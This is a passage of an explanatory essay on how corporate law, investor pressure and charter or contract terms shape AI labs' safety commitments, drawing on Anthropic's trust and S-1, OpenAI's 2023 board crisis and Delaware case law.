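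Shareholders must also avoid selling control to someone who will loot the company. In *Harris v. Carter* (1990), investors had sold control of a small company to buyers who then allegedly stripped its assets. The Court of Chancery ruled that sellers with good reason to suspect a buyer's honesty must investigate. Since 2025, controlling shareholders no longer owe damages for carelessness alone, so a plaintiff would now probably have to show that the sellers knew the buyer was dishonest or deliberately ignored signs of it. The duty protects the company and its remaining shareholders from theft, and a buyer who paid everyone in full and then released dangerous models would not be stealing from them.

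Founders who overrode the trust would also have to satisfy *Sears Hometown* (2024). Under that Court of Chancery decision, a controlling shareholder who refuses to sell, or votes to leave things as they are, owes the other shareholders almost nothing, but one who uses its votes to change the company must not harm the company or the other shareholders knowingly or through gross negligence. Removing the trust would be such a change. But if the founders removed it to accept $110 a share for everyone, the other shareholders would be richer, and it is difficult to see what harm they could claim.

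The founders' duties as controlling shareholders would not require them to choose the careful buyer. When voting as shareholders, they could back the higher bid without considering anyone's safety, although the two who are directors would have to weigh safety against price when acting as board members.

### What Anthropic told its investors

On the front page of its S-1, Anthropic called its governance structure "novel", stated the balancing requirement and referred investors to a set of risk factors solely about governance. Elsewhere it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and told Class A holders that they generally could not affect shareholder votes or the election of directors "regardless of how they vote", as Lichtenberg reports.

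These warnings would help Anthropic's directors if a safety decision cost shareholders money, though they do not replace the directors' duties. Someone who bought at $83 could hardly claim that the company had promised to take the highest bid or had hidden its willingness to slow down for safety. Anthropic showed that willingness when it delayed training its next model in November 2026.

A company can tell investors that safety may cost them money without committing to spend any on it. Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 plays down how much Anthropic would give up, and reads it as saying that the company will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. By his account, Anthropic also told investors that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A director who wanted to sell to the richer, less careful buyer could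 quote that passage as evidence that speed is essential to the company.

### Critics and defenders

The most obvious objection is that the founders have a lot of power for the size of their stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's holding at only about 2%. Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. This concentration of power is useful against a takeover. The New York Times Company has had a similar arrangement for decades, in which a family trust's shares elect about 70% of the board, and supporters credit it with protecting the company's journalism from buyers. Such an arrangement works only as long as the people in control keep their original goals.

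The trust is supposed to guard against a change of heart, but critics have long doubted that it could. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post, pointed out that the trust exists to act against people with enormous financial incentives, and that its agreement could easily leave it too weak to do so, even if nobody had intended that. For three years outsiders could not check, because Anthropic had not published the agreement. The October filing addressed the complaint about secrecy, but the trust may still be too weak if, as Mowshowitz says, founders and employees can overrule the trustees.

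Mowshowitz also describes the trust as a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds partly support him. The S-1 lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have, but the four trustees in office in October were known for global health, national security, economics and physics. They could still judge whether a buyer was trustworthy, which may take more experience of institutions than of machine learning. A better reason for doubt is that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause dangerous development in February 2026, the same month the trust gained the right to elect most of the board.

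*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, defends the trust as an attempt to fit a company's governance to its founders' belief that AI might soon be immensely powerful. The lawyers who wrote it had designed the trust as Anthropic's own counsel, so Fried and Reiter's support counts for more. Although Fried and Reiter worried about termination, they considered Anthropic a better model than OpenAI, according to Fortune. One clear advantage is that Anthropic's trustees, unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, do not also sit on the company's board, and they have no shares to sell.

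OpenAI has a stronger outside check than Anthropic, because a state attorney general can go to court to stop its nonprofit from consenting to a sale. Anthropic was never a charity, so if its founders and employees agreed to remove the trust and sell, no state official would have the job of defending its mission.

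## Can investors push safety commitments aside without a sale?

Investors in an AI developer that stays independent have almost no chance of getting a court to order it to drop a safety commitment. They have far more influence through the money they supply and the directors they elect, and staff who own shares can threaten to leave. Fiduciary duty does not require a company to yield to this pressure, but a company that refuses may run out of money or researchers.

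### Suing over a costly delay

Suppose an ordinary company holds back a finished model for six months and loses $2 billion in profit, and a shareholder with 1% of the stock wants to sue the directors. The company suffered the loss, so the claim belongs to the company, and the shareholder must normally ask the board to bring it. Under Delaware law, the shareholder can skip this step only if specific facts suggest that at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially, for example because they would probably be personally liable. Directors who have an exculpation clause and no personal stake in the delay are unlikely to be liable, so many suits would end at this stage. Even if the shareholder won the full $2 billion, the money would go to the company and add about $20 million to the value of the shareholder's stake.

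If the case went further, the business judgment rule would probably defeat it. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs baseball team sued because it was the only major league team that refused to install floodlights and play at night, when more people would come. Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the stock, allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois appeals court upheld the dismissal because the shareholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The judges added that Wrigley's concern could have a business reason, since a declining neighbourhood might eventually keep customers away.

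Henry Ford partly lost a case of this kind, *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919). He had stopped paying special dividends and made clear that he wanted to share his company's success with workers and car buyers. The Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay shareholders more than $19 million, but it refused to stop the factory expansion that Ford wanted to spend the money on, because that was a business decision. A lab that delayed a model would be in a much safer legal position than one that piled up cash and announced that its shareholders had earned enough, which would run the same risk Ford did.

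In 2022 Disney opposed a Florida law restricting classroom teaching about sexual orientation, and the state's politicians retaliated against the special tax district around its theme park. A shareholder who suspected the directors of wrongdoing asked to inspect the company's records. The Delaware Court of Chancery refused in 2023, finding no evidence of wrongdoing and treating the choice between employees' concerns and political risk as one for the board.

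An AI developer can usually offer a better financial reason for its safety commitments than Wrigley could for his policy, because an accident might ruin the company. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). At a public benefit corporation (PBC), investors face further obstacles from the ownership threshold for suits over the balancing requirement and from the statutory safe harbour.

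Shareholders have had more success suing boards that gave too little attention to safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products killed three people. The board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety, and the court held that directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set one up. Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, and their insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it in 2021. Such claims are also hard to win, and the duty requires a monitoring system but no particular level of caution. Even so, directors have more reason to fear a lawsuit for ignoring a dangerous model than for delaying it.

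### Suing over what the company said

Investors can also sue a company for misleading them. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that they lost money as a result. They can bring such a claim over a false assurance about safety. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although it knew that a flight-control system posed a safety problem. In 2022, it paid $200 million to settle charges by the federal securities regulator.

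A broken promise is harder to punish than a false statement of fact. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received anything close to that. To win a fraud case over such a promise, an investor would normally have to prove that the company did not intend to keep the promise when making it. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over general statements such as "safety is our priority", because they think no reasonable investor would rely on such statements.

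The same rule applies when a company hides a cost from investors. If a listed lab told investors that its next model was on schedule after its executives had decided to delay it, the investors could have a strong fraud claim. Silence is usually safer, because the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* (2024) that an omission breaks this rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Stricter rules apply to the documents for a public offering, where investors can sue the company over an important error or omission without proving that anyone intended it.

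None of these claims would make a lab abandon its safety commitment, because the remedy is money for investors who paid too much for their shares.

### Pressure without a lawsuit

Shareholders who dislike a company's priorities can vote for other directors, or pressure the current board by threatening to. In June 2020, 99% of the votes cast by shareholders of Danone, the French food company, supported writing social and environmental goals into its articles. Less than a year later, after investment funds with small stakes complained about poor returns, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change, though the goals stayed in the articles. Public investors could not easily put such pressure on Anthropic's board, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust control the election of directors.

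Preferred shareholders in private companies often have power out of proportion to their numbers. The Delaware Court of Chancery's 2013 *Trados* ruling shows how they can use it. Trados, a translation software company, had taken money from venture capital firms, whose preferred shares entitled them to the first $57.9 million from a sale. The board sold the company in 2005 for $60 million. Managers received $7.8 million under a bonus plan, the preferred shareholders received $52.2 million, and the common shareholders received nothing.

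Preferred shareholders can gain from a quick sale even when waiting would be better for the company as a whole. Suppose they are owed the first $100 million from the sale of a lab and nothing more. The lab could be sold today for $100 million, or it could spend two years on careful testing, with an even chance of then being worth $250 million or $40 million. After waiting, the lab would be worth $145 million on average, but the preferred shareholders would get only $70 million of that, so they want to sell now. The common shareholders want to wait, because they would get $75 million on average instead of nothing.

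In *Trados*, the court found that six of the seven directors had conflicts of interest and had not followed a fair process. The directors still won, because the common shares had been worthless before the sale and the price was therefore fair. The court also said that investors, as shareholders, may use a contractual veto selfishly or refuse to put in more money, but a director they appointed may not favour them at the common shareholders' expense. Preferred shares usually convert into common stock when a company lists, so investors tend to lose these veto rights then.

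Lenders can set conditions too. When the student lender MPower was rescued, its creditors gained the right to appoint most of its board. An AI lab's largest bills may come from the companies that supply its computing power. Spending commitments to those companies don't forbid a pause, but they make a long one expensive because the lab still owes the money. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, cites outside estimates that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $380 billion on computing, much of it with companies that also own its shares. If those payments ran evenly over ten years, six weeks' worth would be about $4.4 billion, although the lab could still use the chips during a pause to serve customers or do research.

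### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board and no legal power to reverse the decision. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, and then assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them. By 20 November nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

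The employees had a great deal of money at stake. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering valuing their own holdings at zero. The purchase went ahead in February 2024, after Altman's return, at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft also had power over OpenAI through its servers. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to them.

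Money may not explain everything, since the board gave almost no reasons for dismissing Altman, even to its staff, and many of them admired him. The Harvard chapter describes its account as speculative. It is also unclear how much the dismissal was about safety, because the board did not accuse Altman of breaking a particular safety commitment.

Helen Toner, one of the directors, told The Wall Street Journal that a lawyer for the company had warned board members that they would breach their fiduciary duties if OpenAI collapsed. She considered this an attempt to intimidate them. The warning was misleading, because the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's mission and could lawfully have accepted serious damage to the business if they honestly and carefully concluded that the mission required it. Reuters also reported that some investors were considering suing the board, but none did.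 The directors gave way because they were about to lose the staff, and perhaps the computing power, that OpenAI needed.

### SoftBank's $20 billion condition

Investors used conditions on new money to press for OpenAI's restructuring. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let investors ask for their money back if the company did not convert to a for-profit structure within two years. On 31 March 2025 it announced a round of up to $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, which planned to bring in other investors for $10 billion of the total. OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April and $30 billion in December, but SoftBank disclosed that the December payment could fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

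OpenAI therefore stood to lose $20 billion, half of the round, if it kept its old structure. This was ordinary bargaining, since SoftBank had no duty to invest and the nonprofit's directors had no duty to accept its terms.

SoftBank did not withdraw in May, when OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. It got much of what it wanted when the restructuring replaced capped profits with ordinary shares, and it completed its investment in December. SoftBank's condition concerned OpenAI's legal form and did not require changes to the company's safety testing.

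### Did investors make Anthropic drop its pause commitment?

Some safety commitments have weakened without any known demand from an investor. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026 and removed its commitment to pause.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* makes the fullest case that money was behind Anthropic's decision. The company was worth about $4 billion when it adopted the policy in September 2023. It removed the pause commitment in the month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. By June, according to the essay, PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's valuation made sense only if the company earned between $345 billion and $450 billion in revenue in 2030. The essay argues that Anthropic had promised investors rapid growth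 and the public a willingness to stop, and that it weakened its promise to the public when the two conflicted.

The timing of the change is weak evidence of investor pressure, because Anthropic's valuation was rising throughout this period and almost any decision would have coincided with a higher one. No public document shows an investor asking for the change. The original policy was also weaker than many people remembered. Its safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if safeguards fell behind, and Anthropic could revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In 2026 Anthropic gave competition as a reason for the change, which is consistent with that clause. The research organisation GovAI largely accepted the argument that one company acting alone could not solve the problem.

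But competition and investor pressure are hard to separate. A lab that falls behind may struggle to raise money for its next model, so investors can influence it before any of them complains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive acknowledged that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom (Amodei, 2026). Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and added that Anthropic was winning the race.

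People with no reason to care about the share price later gained more oversight of Anthropic, which does not fit a simple story of investors taking over. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board on 14 April, seven weeks after the change. Later versions of the policy let the trust demand outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The added oversight did not include the power to stop the company from training a new model.

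### The training delay of November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

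The shares opened about 7% higher and closed up nearly 16%, at $106.45. That added about $190 billion to Anthropic's value in a day, according to 정's *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (2026). On 3 December they reached a record of $118.86, which valued the company at $1.57 trillion, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026).

The shares were already recovering from a sharp fall before the announcement, so the $190 billion gain does not show how much investors valued six weeks of caution. On 24 November the shares dropped 9% and traded below the $83 offering price (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). They touched a low of $73.85 that week (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). The size of the rise on 30 November implies that the previous close was about $92, so more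 than half of the recovery from the low came before the announcement.

Other news was moving the market that day. Technology shares rose generally, with Alphabet up 7.4%. Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in some encryption, and shares in cybersecurity companies jumped. Investors may have been buying because the report suggested that Anthropic's models were extremely capable. Some may also have liked Amodei's call for laws to slow the whole industry, since that could help the company in the lead. 정 reports two views, that the safety measures had increased trust in the company and that bargain hunters were buying after the previous week's fall.

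The rise does show that a listed lab can announce a short delay without an immediate shareholder revolt. News outlets had reported no shareholder suit over the delay by early December 2026. One would be difficult to bring, because investors who bought in the offering at $83 and still held their shares had made money, and anyone who sold at the $73.85 low, losing $9.15 a share, had done so before Anthropic announced the delay. A plaintiff would have a stronger case with evidence that Anthropic had already decided on the delay when it sold the shares and had left it out of the prospectus.

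In September, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The suit concerns an alleged agreement between competitors and does not accuse directors of neglecting shareholders. A company that decides on its own to delay a model is in a much stronger position under competition law.

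This was still a mild test of investor pressure. Six weeks is a short delay, the share price rose, and outside shareholders could not have replaced the board if they had objected. Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if its safety work is not ready by January. Investors might be less patient if a rival released a better model in the meantime.

### Amoral drift

The economists Hart and Zingales predict that public companies will shed their social commitments, a process they call "amoral drift". They think it can happen even when many shareholders support the commitments. Suppose a shareholder owns 100 shares in a lab, and a bidder who will drop its safety policy offers $10 a share more than the shares are worth today. She would gain $1,000 by selling. If the decision were entirely hers, she would give up $5,000 to save the policy. But if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that her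 shares will decide the outcome, refusing to sell is worth half a cent to her. She sells, and so does everyone else who reasons this way. A board that expects this may drop the policy first, so that no bidder can profit by dropping it.

Directors of a Delaware company owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company. The Court of Chancery applied this rule in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), when it dismissed a Meta shareholder's claim that the directors should consider the harm that Meta's conduct did to its investors' other holdings. An investor who fears that one lab's recklessness could damage the whole economy therefore cannot use fiduciary duty to make the lab more careful. Hart and Zingales think that companies should pursue what their shareholders want as people, including a safer world, and not just a higher share price, but Delaware's courts have not adopted that idea.

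The threat of a takeover is weak at most leading AI developers. Buyers cannot outvote the people who control OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX, and Microsoft is too large for almost anyone to buy. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore adapts the argument. It says that OpenAI and Anthropic weakened ordinary shareholders but gave large stakes to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and technology suppliers whom the companies cannot easily replace. An unhappy ordinary investor can sell, but these groups can shut down the business. The chapter's main evidence is the November 2023 crisis, which strongly supports the claim that such groups can defeat a board.

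It is weaker evidence that they will always choose profit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rivals became more interested in those practices after losing candidates. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but some researchers have acted on such views. According to Nolan, several prominent safety researchers have recently broken with Anthropic, some because they think it has pushed the industry towards AI that builds its own successors. Staff who care about safety can also threaten to leave.

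Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that the convictions of a company's leaders matter more than its legal form. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded broader use of Anthropic's models, and the company refused to let them be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions in revenue were at risk. OpenAI, which has more elaborate controls to protect its mission, did not visibly resist the government's demands. Goldblatt concludes that Anthropic refused because its leader was willing to risk the business.

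Two companies' responses to one dispute cannot prove a general rule, and Anthropic's own conduct complicates the explanation. Its leaders dropped the pause commitment in the same month that they defied the Pentagon. They may have thought the commitment had become useless, in which case conviction could explain both decisions. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests that investors may also treat the two kinds of commitment differently. The refusal was public and easy to understand, and Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion by late May. Few people outside the field noticed when SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. On this view, investors will tolerate or even reward caution that customers can see, but have little reason to defend a promise about training that customers don't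 know about.

Leaders with strong convictions also need enough power to act on them. OpenAI's directors dismissed a popular chief executive in 2023 but backed down because the staff and Microsoft could take the company's work elsewhere. Faber was committed to Danone's social goals, but he could not stop its board from removing him. Amodei could announce a delay eleven days after a listing partly because public investors had no practical way to remove him.

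## Which terms could protect safety commitments from a determined buyer?

A lab can make itself almost impossible to buy without the consent of people who would gain nothing from the sale. Making safety commitments permanent is harder, because anyone with the power to refuse a sale or an amendment can also agree to it. Statutes bind a lab whatever its owners want, but current statutes let the company decide most of what its safety policy says.

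*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes protections that Hart and Zingales, the economists who predicted amoral drift, suggested for a founder who wants to keep a company "clean". They include clauses in the certificate of incorporation, shares with unequal voting rights, and an entrenched board like a charitable foundation's. All of these take power from ordinary shareholders. Contracts, a different legal form and state law offer other kinds of protection.

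| Term | What it stops | How it can fail | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause ranking safety above profit | Directors putting the share price first | Board and shareholders amend it, or a merger replaces it | Shareholders, and sometimes the attorney general |
| Special share with a veto | Mergers, asset sales and amendments | The holder consents or gives up the share | The holder |
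| Directors chosen by a trust or charity | A buyer electing its own board | Others override the trust, or the trustees change their minds | The trustees, and the attorney general for a charity |
| Supermajority vote | A bare majority approving a merger or amendment | The buyer gathers enough votes | Shareholders |
| Staggered board and poison pill | A quick hostile purchase | The board drops the pill, or the buyer wins two elections | The board |
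| Contract with a shareholder | Acts named in the contract | The two sides amend it, or the company breaches it and pays | The shareholder who signed |
| Limited liability company | Claims that managers owed investors the best price | Members amend the agreement, or a merger replaces it | Anyone to whom the agreement gives rights |
| Promise in a merger agreement | A new owner dropping the safety policy | The promise expires, or nobody has the right to sue | Anyone to whom the agreement gives rights |
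| Nevada or Texas incorporation | Many suits over a refusal to sell | Directors choose the money anyway | Nobody can compel caution |
| State safety law | Breaking a published framework or hiding incidents | The company rewrites its framework, or lawmakers change the law | The state |

### A clause that ranks safety above profit

A certificate of incorporation can govern how directors decide, as OpenAI Group's does by requiring them to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. It can also restrict what the company may do, because the Delaware Code allows "express limitations" on a company's purposes. A lab could use such a limitation to ban itself from releasing any model that an outside laboratory had not tested.

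A ban on releasing untested models is easier to enforce than a rule that ranks safety above profit. To prove that directors put profit first, a plaintiff needs evidence of their reasons, but to prove a breach of the ban, the plaintiff only has to show that the company released an untested model. Under section 124 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a shareholder can ask a court to stop the company from exceeding its powers, and the company can recover its losses from the directors responsible. The attorney general can seek an order against "unauthorized business" or ask the court to dissolve the company. The 2% ownership threshold for suits over a public benefit corporation's balancing requirement probably would not apply, so someone with a single share could sue.

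No AI developer appears to have faced a suit of this kind. Section 124 also protects people who deal with the company by keeping a contract valid even if the company had no power to sign it. A court can set the contract aside only if all its parties are in the lawsuit and the result would be fair.

Drafting the ban would be difficult. A test that makes sense in 2026 may be useless by 2029, but a clause broad enough to last, such as a ban on "unsafe" models, gives a judge little to apply. The clause also needs another term to protect it, because a buyer who controls the board and most of the votes could delete it soon after the purchase unless the certificate requires more than a majority vote to amend it.

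### A share that can veto a sale

Section 151 of the Delaware Code lets a Delaware company create a class of stock with any special voting powers set out in its certificate of incorporation. A lab could give one such share to a trust or charity and require the holder's consent to any merger, sale of assets or change to the certificate.

The wording of a protective term matters because a merger can replace a company's certificate of incorporation without formally amending it. In *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries*, a 1989 case that arose from Time's purchase of Warner, holders of Warner preferred stock claimed the right to a separate vote on the merger. The Delaware Court of Chancery rejected the claim because their clause did not clearly cover changes made through a merger.

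Better drafting protected Avatex's preferred shareholders nine years later, because their clause expressly covered mergers. The company planned to merge into a subsidiary, Xetava. The preferred shareholders would have received about 73% of Xetava's common stock, according to the opinion on Justia, but would have lost their special rights.

Benchmark, a venture capital firm, lost a similar dispute in 2002. It held preferred stock in Juniper, a financial company that needed $50 million from the Canadian bank CIBC. Juniper used a merger to rewrite its certificate of incorporation, and the stake of Benchmark's class was due to fall from about 29% to 7%, according to the Delaware Courts opinion. Benchmark could veto harmful changes to its rights and the issue of new stock, as Business Law Today describes, but neither veto expressly covered a merger. The Court of Chancery let the deal go ahead.

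A lab's veto should therefore include the words "by merger or otherwise" and cover exclusive licences of the models and moves to another state. OpenAI's terms contain similar merger wording. In May 2026, Anthropic's trust had no veto over a sale, only a right to five days' notice of certain major transactions, as Fried and Reiter reported.

Even a well-drafted veto does not stop shareholders from selling their shares, because the company is not a party to those sales. A buyer could acquire 90% of the stock, elect the board and weaken the safety policy without proposing a merger. Preventing that requires someone other than the buyer to choose the directors.

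### Directors the buyer cannot elect

OpenAI and Anthropic both let a charity or trust appoint most of the board, so buying ordinary shares is not enough to take over either company. But a majority of seats may not be enough to make every board decision. Before Anthropic's listing, its certificate referred to an investors' agreement under which some decisions might need approval from either an investor-elected director or 61% of the board. The trust's four directors out of seven made up only 57%. Fried and Reiter could not tell which decisions this covered, because the agreement was not public, but it could have let the trust's directors block major decisions but not make them alone.

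Someone must also be able to enforce the trust if the trustees neglect its purpose. A state attorney general can do this for a charity, but Anthropic's trust is not a charity. Its terms let groups of shareholders enforce it if they have held enough stock for long enough, according to Fried and Reiter. Those shareholders may be the ones who most want to sell. A lab could instead give this power to a university or a safety research institute, and set aside money for its legal costs.

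### Supermajorities, staggered boards and poison pills

A certificate of incorporation can require, say, 80% of the votes for a merger or a change to the safety clause. Under Delaware law, repealing that requirement takes the same 80%. Holders of just over 20% could then block a buyer from doing either, but a buyer that acquired 80% of the votes could do both. The rule would also make it harder for shareholders to strengthen a weak safety clause.

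Section 203 of the Delaware Code, *Business combinations with interested stockholders* (2022), protects listed companies by default. It bars a company from merging with an "interested stockholder", generally someone with at least 15% of the votes, for three years after that person reaches the threshold. The bar does not apply if the board approved the purchase beforehand, or if the buyer reached 85% of the voting stock in the same transaction that took it past 15%. The board and holders of two-thirds of the other shares can also approve a merger later. Section 203 therefore slows down a hostile buyer but does not stop one the board has invited.

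A buyer usually needs two annual elections to win a majority on a staggered board, because shareholders normally cannot remove its directors early without cause. A poison pill can keep the buyer from acquiring more shares in the meantime, but directors who favour the buyer can cancel it once they have a majority.

In the 1990s some companies tried to take that power away from future boards. Toll Brothers, a housebuilder, adopted a pill that only its existing directors or their chosen successors could cancel, and in 1998 the Court of Chancery allowed a shareholder's challenge to proceed. Later that year, in *Quickturn*, the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a pill that barred a newly elected board from cancelling it for six months if doing so would help a buyer. A lab therefore cannot use a pill to bind its future directors. If the lab has a staggered board, a pill may give cautious directors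 a year or two, in which they must persuade shareholders that their plan is better.

### Contracts with shareholders after Moelis

When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, its founder, Ken Moelis, held 96.8% of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). He also signed an agreement with the company to protect his power if his share of the votes fell. Justia's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* describes the agreement, which let him approve many board decisions in advance, choose most of the directors and decide who sat on board committees.

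A pension fund sued in 2023, and in February 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down many of these terms because Moelis had put his powers in a contract, whereas section 141(a) allows such limits on the board's authority in the certificate of incorporation. The ruling threatened similar agreements at many other companies, and within months the legislature responded by adding section 122(18), effective 1 August 2024.

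The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling on 20 January 2026 because the fund had waited almost nine years to sue. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the company could lawfully have put the same terms in its certificate. The terms were therefore "voidable", so a court could cancel them, but a plaintiff who sued too late could lose the right to ask. The court did not decide whether the agreement had violated section 141(a) (Stark, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery on Significant Governance Case*). Section 122(18) matters more for new agreements than that unanswered question.

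Under section 122(18), a company can promise a current or future shareholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with the consent of a named person or body. A lab could sell one share to a safety institute and promise not to release its most capable models without the institute's approval. It would not need to amend its certificate. Because the company that survives a merger takes on the old company's contracts, the promise could also outlast a merger that removed a safety clause from the certificate.

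According to the official explanation in the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024), a contract under the section can impose remedies only on the company, and directors keep their fiduciary duties when they decide whether to sign, perform or break it, including during a sale. If an ordinary lab's board had agreed to sell for cash, shareholders could argue that the board should break the safety contract if doing so would raise the sale price by more than the damages. A court can also refuse to enforce the contract if the directors breached their duties by signing it, much as the *QVC* court refused to let Paramount rely on its agreement with Viacom.

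The institute would also need a stronger remedy than ordinary damages, which might be close to nothing because the institute would lose no money if the lab released a dangerous model. The contract should let the institute ask for a court order and require the lab to give notice early enough for a court to act. The institute could still agree to weaker terms, for instance if it came to depend on the lab's donations.

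Section 122(18) is just as useful to investors who want less caution. A large investor could refuse to fund a lab unless it promises not to delay a finished model for more than a month without the investor's consent. A lab can forbid such contracts in its certificate of incorporation.

### A company without fiduciary duties

A limited liability company (LLC) has members instead of shareholders, and a contract among them sets most of its rules. Delaware's LLC statute allows fiduciary duties to be "expanded or restricted or eliminated" by that contract. The contract cannot eliminate the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, which stops one side from defeating the bargain through arbitrary or unreasonable conduct. The contract could tell managers to refuse any buyer they considered unsafe, and investors could not then claim that the managers owed them the best price. The contract can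 also give enforceable rights to people who are not members, so an outside institute could sue to protect the safety terms.

OpenAI's business was an LLC until October 2025, and its agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The legal freedom this gave the board did not protect the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 or stop investors from pressing for a more conventional structure.

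An LLC agreement can also free managers from any duty to consider the public. Members can amend the agreement under whatever procedure it sets, and a merger can replace it, so its safety terms need the same "by merger or otherwise" wording that a special share needs.

### Promises that outlast the sale

A lab can also ask the buyer to promise in the merger agreement to keep its safety policy. But most merger agreements don't let outsiders enforce them. Once the deal closes, the buyer owns the lab and the former shareholders have their money, so nobody is left with both the right and a reason to sue. Most of the claims by Ben & Jerry's former directors failed partly because their agreement gave them no right to sue on the company's behalf.

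A lab could avoid this problem by giving a named institute the right to inspect the models' safety records, receive notice of changes and seek a court order. The agreement would also need to bind later owners and require the institute's consent to any amendment. An ordinary company's directors could obtain such a promise only if it cost shareholders nothing, while directors of a public benefit corporation could accept a lower sale price to get it.

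A merger agreement could also tie some of the price to the safety promise. Suppose the buyer of a lab with 100 million shares agrees to pay the former shareholders another $5 a share if it drops the lab's safety policy within five years. Breaking the promise would cost the buyer $500 million. A 2024 change to Delaware law, in the same bill as section 122(18), confirms that a merger agreement can appoint a representative to collect such payments for former shareholders. However, the representative's power comes only from the shareholders' rights under the agreement, so the representative could not act for the public.

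The payment could not be too large, because courts generally refuse to enforce a sum set to punish a breach rather than to estimate the loss. The 2024 law relaxed that rule for a buyer who fails to complete a merger, but not for promises about what happens after the merger. A buyer who expected to make more than $500 million by dropping the policy could choose to drop it and pay.

### Would moving to Nevada or Texas help?

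Nevada's corporation statute requires directors to act in good faith and "with a view to the interests of the corporation". They do not have to treat the effect on any one group, including shareholders, "as a dominant factor". A board can resist a takeover it considers "opposed to or not in the best interest of the corporation", though it must meet a stricter test if its defence interferes with shareholders' right to elect or remove directors. Directors owe damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law.

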